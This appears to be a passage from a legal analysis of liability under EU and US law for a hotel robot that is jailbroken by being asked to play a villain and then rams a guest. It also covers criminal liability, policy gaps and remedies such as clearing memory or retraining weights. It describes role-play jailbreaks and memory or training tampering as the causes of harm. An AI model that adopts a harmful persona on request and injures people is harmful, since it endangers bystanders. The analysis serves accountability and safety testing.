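A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use, including misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances". The European Parliament and Council give the behavior of children as an example. But in a passage about proving defects, they limit foreseeable use to what could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour".

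Bored guests will predictably ask a hotel robot to play a villain, which is legal. The robot's maker might argue that it had to prepare for these requests, but not for guests who commit a crime by ordering the robot to assault someone.

This argument probably wouldn't help the maker much, because whether a robot is defective doesn't depend on who is talking to it. If the robot rams people when someone gives it a role as a joke, it is defective, and it is just as defective when a criminal gives it the role. The maker of a defective product isn't less liable because someone else's act also contributed to the injury. The maker would have a better case if the jailbreak had taken an expert weeks of work, since the public may not be entitled to expect protection against that.

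One example of such an outside act in the Directive is exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability. It is unclear whether talking a robot into a role counts. The guest doesn't need to settle this, because a product can be defective without having a cybersecurity vulnerability. A warning against asking the robot to play a villain wouldn't protect the maker either, since a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

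The maker can be liable whether the robot was already disposed to ram people when given the role or developed that tendency after the sale. If the disposition was already in the weights, the defect was present when the maker sold the robot. If the tendency developed later, for example from notes in the robot's stored memory, the maker can still be liable. The European Parliament and Council write that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior should remain liable for the harm that behavior causes. A maker can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale, but not if the defect is due to software within its control.

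The outcome depends more on who was hurt. Liability can fall, even to zero, if the injured person was also at fault. The table applies only if the robot was defective.

| Variation on the hotel case | Effect on the maker's liability |
|---|---|
| The visitor wanted the guest hurt | His act does not reduce it |
| The visitor expected only a performance | His act does not reduce it, and the use was easier to foresee |
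| The robot hits the visitor himself | A court may reduce it if he was at fault |
| A child gives the robot the role and is hurt | The use was foreseeable; any reduction depends on whether the child counts as being at fault |
| A child gives it the role and a parent is hurt | A court may reduce it, because the fault of someone the parent is responsible for can count |
| The hotel's owner gives it the role and is hurt | A court may reduce it if she was at fault, as it may if she neglected an update that would have prevented the injury |

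Howell, who asked Max to shoot him, is in the same position as the visitor who is himself hit. A court might decide that he accepted the risk of being hit by a pellet but not of something worse.

### What the maker knew

A maker that knew a role could defeat the robot's refusals and said nothing is morally far worse than one that tested carefully and missed the problem. The maker's actual knowledge matters much less under the Directive. It can avoid liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available while the robot was within its control, so not having read the research is no defence.

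A robot usually stays within its maker's control as long as the maker can send it updates. Suppose the maker sold the hotel's robot before anyone had discovered that giving a robot a role could jailbreak it, but kept updating the robot for three years after the sale. Discoveries made during those years could defeat the defense.

The maker may reply that the studies from 2024 tested other robots. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) gives this reply some support, because it describes the defense as specific to the product and defect in question. But the defense depends on whether the maker could have discovered the weakness, and trying a few roles on its own robot would have taken little effort. EU countries can also restrict this defense for particular kinds of product.

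The guest can't look inside the planner to find out why the robot rammed her, but a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. If she would still face excessive difficulty proving the defect because the technology is so complex, the court must presume a defect once she shows that one is likely, unless the maker proves otherwise. She doesn't have to explain how the model works. Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive", according to Eversheds Sutherland, which makes the presumption easier to use. If another person has already proved that a robot from the same production series was defective, a court can also find this one defective without separate proof.

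### Which robots the new rules cover

The Directive applies only to products that reach the EU market, or enter service there, after 8 December 2026. The original text had "after 9 December", so neither the old rules nor the new ones seemed to cover a robot first sold on 9 December. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date in May.

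If the hotel's robot was already on the market, the rules from 1985 still apply, even if the injury is recent. A later update might change this, because under the Directive a product counts as newly supplied once a software update substantially modifies it. Replacing the planner with a very different model might qualify if it created a new risk that the maker had not foreseen in the original risk assessment.

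The guest's claim also depends on whether her country has put the Directive into national law, which every EU country had to do by 9 December. Eversheds Sutherland published a count on 3 November, apparently made about a month earlier, in which only Hungary and Croatia had finished. Twelve others had started, and 13 had reported no significant progress. Germany's parliament then passed its law in October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, a press release from the Social Democrats' parliamentary group (SPD-Bundestagsfraktion). *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that the new German rules cover AI systems from 9 December. Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). A guest injured in a country that missed the deadline may have to rely on its older law for the time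 being.

Britain has not changed its rules. The Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, proposed in October 2026 that software and AI systems should count as products. Its final report is due in late 2027, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

### Safety rules that could help the guest

A court must also presume that a product is defective if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of injury that occurred. One such rule could come from the EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027 under its published text. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) quotes the regulation's requirement that a machine must not "perform actions beyond its defined task and movement space". The guest could argue that the robot's defined task was carrying luggage, not ramming people. The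 maker might answer that driving across the lobby was within both the task and the space, and that the guest happened to be in the way.

The robot's records could matter as much as its movements. According to Perlo and colleagues, the Machinery Regulation requires makers to keep data about a machine's safety-related decisions for a year, while the AI Act requires at least six months for high-risk systems. If the law requires a robot to be able to log its operation and it can't, the guest can again rely on a presumption that the robot is defective.

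The AI Act sets stricter duties for systems that could do more harm, but the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Until they apply, the guest can't use a breach of them to establish a defect. She can still try to prove that the robot was less safe than people are entitled to expect, and the maker would find it hard to argue that they are entitled to expect no protection against injury by a luggage robot.

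### Foreseeable misuse in the United States

Product liability in the United States is mainly state law, so the details vary. In many states, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks. Misuse doesn't protect a maker who should have foreseen it. It would probably be easy to foresee a playful visitor or a child asking the robot to play a villain.

The maker has a better argument when the visitor is malicious. Courts sometimes treat a later act as a superseding cause, meaning it was so unexpected that the maker is no longer legally responsible for the injury. Deliberate crimes are more likely to qualify than pranks. But the maker usually remains responsible if the danger of that very crime is what made the product unsafe. For example, a company whose locks open with any key can't call a burglar's act a superseding cause. Someone who persuades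 a robot to attack is much like the burglar if the robot's safety training is partly meant to make it refuse to attack people.

If the guest claims that the maker was negligent, its knowledge matters more than it does under the EU Directive. Judge Learned Hand gave a well-known test for carelessness in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

cost of the precaution < probability of the injury × size of the loss

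Suppose a guardrail would cost $100 per robot per year and prevent every injury of this kind. If one robot in 200 would otherwise injure somebody each year, with an average loss of $40,000, the expected loss is $200 per robot, and leaving out the guardrail is careless. If one in 1,000 would, the expected loss is $40, and leaving it out looks reasonable. These numbers are invented, and in a real case the two sides would argue about the probability. A maker that had never tested its robot in a role would struggle to defend a low estimate. If the maker knew about the danger and hid it, many states would also allow punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's losses.

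If the robot injured the visitor himself, most states would reduce his compensation in proportion to his share of the fault. A court that held him 60% responsible for losses of $40,000 might award him $16,000. In some states, he would get nothing because he was more than half to blame.

### Can the visitor be guilty of a crime?

Suppose the visitor had given a human porter a poisoned drink to take to the guest, and the porter did not know it was poisoned. In many legal systems, the visitor would be as guilty as if he had handed it over himself. Lawyers call the porter an innocent agent, meaning a guiltless person whom someone else uses to commit a crime.

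A robot fits this rule easily, though a prosecutor may not need the rule. If the robot is legally just an object, the visitor used it to attack the guest, as he might have used a parked car by releasing its brake. If the role changed the robot's disposition, the robot is more like the porter with the drugged coffee, who would also be an innocent agent. Even if courts came to accept that the villain had a mind, the visitor could still be guilty of using it or encouraging it to commit the crime.

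The visitor's own state of mind matters much more. Ganado Advocates, a firm in Malta, says the need to prove criminal intent under Maltese law is an obstacle to holding anyone criminally responsible for what an AI system does. The firm distinguishes people who act in good faith from those who deliberately use AI to hurt others. If the visitor told the robot to break the guest's wrist and meant it, his intent would be easier to prove than the rest of the case.

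A visitor who expected only a performance didn't intend the injury, but he might still be reckless if he knew that the robot could really hit somebody and went ahead anyway. The saved conversation might help to show this, for example if he asked how hard the trolley could hit. It might also matter whether he had seen Howell's video, because if he had, he could hardly say he didn't know about the danger.

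A child below the age of criminal responsibility couldn't be guilty. If an adult, intending to hurt the guest, had told the child what to ask for, the adult could be guilty, because the adult would have used both the child and the robot to cause the injury.

The maker would usually be harder to convict, because a company that sells an unsafe robot rarely wants anyone to get hurt. Some countries criminalize serious carelessness, particularly when somebody dies. In those countries, a maker that had ignored repeated reports of the same weakness would be most at risk of conviction.

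### What existing policy leaves out

Perlo and colleagues reviewed policy on robots, self-driving cars and AI agents in the United States, the EU and Britain. They found no adequate process for certifying robots that move freely through homes and businesses, few reliable tests of such robots' safety, and unclear rules for monitoring them after sale. They recommend testing that includes resistance to jailbreaks. A laboratory that checks only the hotel robot's brakes and wheels could approve it without testing how it behaves when told to play a role.

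They describe the rules on liability as "muddy" and ask who should answer for an injury when a robot acts without supervision. It could be the person who gave the last instruction, the software developer or the original manufacturer. They also ask what happens when somebody installs a new model on an old robot.

The EU's new Directive partly settles who is liable. If the maker supplies or authorizes the new model, it remains liable for defects the model causes, and the injured person can also claim against the developer of a defective model. But the Directive doesn't specify what the hotel owes its guests. It also sets no standard for how much resistance to jailbreaks the public is entitled to expect, so courts will have to decide that case by case.

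One solution is to name a responsible party in advance. Perlo and colleagues point to Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, under which an approved company, usually the manufacturer or fleet operator, takes legal responsibility while a car drives itself. They also describe a German rule that makes a car's keeper (roughly, its owner) strictly liable when the car needs little human input. The EU requires each drone flight to have a remote pilot who is responsible for it.

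Some of these rules would suit the hotel better than others. A company that approves the robot for use can test and update it. Making the hotel strictly liable, like the keeper of a car, would give the guest somebody nearby to claim against, although the hotel can't retrain the model. Perlo and colleagues object that holding the keeper liable overlooks the relationships among the manufacturer, the software updater, the operator and the owner. Copying the drone rule would be worst, because it might make the receptionist the robot's "pilot" and therefore a moral crumple zone by law.

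Perlo and colleagues also worry that relying strictly on product liability could deter companies from making useful robots. But Barez, one of the co-authors, writes in his own article that until regulators clearly assign liability, he expects market pressure to keep pushing companies to deploy robots quickly instead of engineering them carefully for safety. Both could be right because a company may hold back if it can't estimate its liability and may take too many risks if it expects somebody else to pay. A clear minimum standard for resisting jailbreaks would help with both problems.

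### What to do with the robot afterward

The hotel should stop the robot that same night and save a copy of the conversation, sensor reports and stored memory before anybody clears them. These records are the best evidence of what the visitor asked for and why the robot acted. The maker should keep its own records too, because a court must presume that the robot was defective if the maker fails to disclose relevant evidence when the court requires it.

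The right remedy depends on whether the harmful disposition belonged to the model's weights, to the model together with its context, or to the whole robot.

| Source of the harmful disposition | Remedy | Who can usually provide it | Robots affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The role in the conversation | Clear the context | Hotel | This one |
| Notes in stored memory | Erase the notes | Hotel or maker | This one, unless others share the memory |
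| Standing instructions | Rewrite them | Whoever wrote them | All robots with the same instructions |
| Weights | Retrain or replace the model | Model's developer, or the maker by changing models | All robots using the model, including other makers' |
| Lack of an adequate guardrail | Update or recall the robot | Maker | All robots with the same design |

Clearing the context may make the robot safe for the next guest who wants a suitcase carried, but the model's weights still make it likely to respond the same way when another visitor asks for a villain. The hotel might honestly believe it had fixed the problem, since the robot would behave normally until somebody tried the role again. Retraining changes the weights, but it can also fail, because the retrained model might still act on a harmful note in the robot's stored memory.

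More than one remedy is often necessary. Suppose the hotel had instructed the robot to always act like a mischievous pirate, and the role the visitor gave it led to the injury only in combination with those instructions. Rewriting the instructions would quickly stop this failure. But if another hotel gave its robot a similar character, the same model could cause the same kind of injury there, so the developer would still need to fix the model.

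Investigators can look for the source of the behavior by resetting a copy of the robot in stages. They should also give the copy the visitor's role again after a full reset, with a dummy in place of the guest. If the role causes the same behavior, clearing the context was not enough. If it also does so with the same model in another maker's robot, the weights are probably part of the cause, and the developer should warn its other customers.

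The fault behind an injury may lie outside the part of the robot that hurt the person. *SoK*, a survey of research on robot security (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), classifies each risk by where somebody introduced it instead of where its effects appeared. For example, a model that someone tampered with during training can make a robot's arm move dangerously, and replacing the arm wouldn't help. The survey also separates the robot from the cloud services and memory that support it. The hotel may be unable to fix the problem itself, because the company that runs those services holds the notes that need erasing.

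Makers may hesitate to send out a fix in case it looks like an admission that the robot was defective. The EU Directive reduces this worry: a recall alone doesn't create a presumption of defect, and an update alone doesn't make the earlier version defective. The Directive doesn't oblige makers to provide updates, but a maker that fails to supply one needed to keep the robot safe can't escape liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale. If the maker supplies the update and the hotel ignores it, the maker may have a defense for a weakness that emerged after the sale. It would have no such defense for a weakness present from the start, and the guest might then have claims against both the maker and the hotel.
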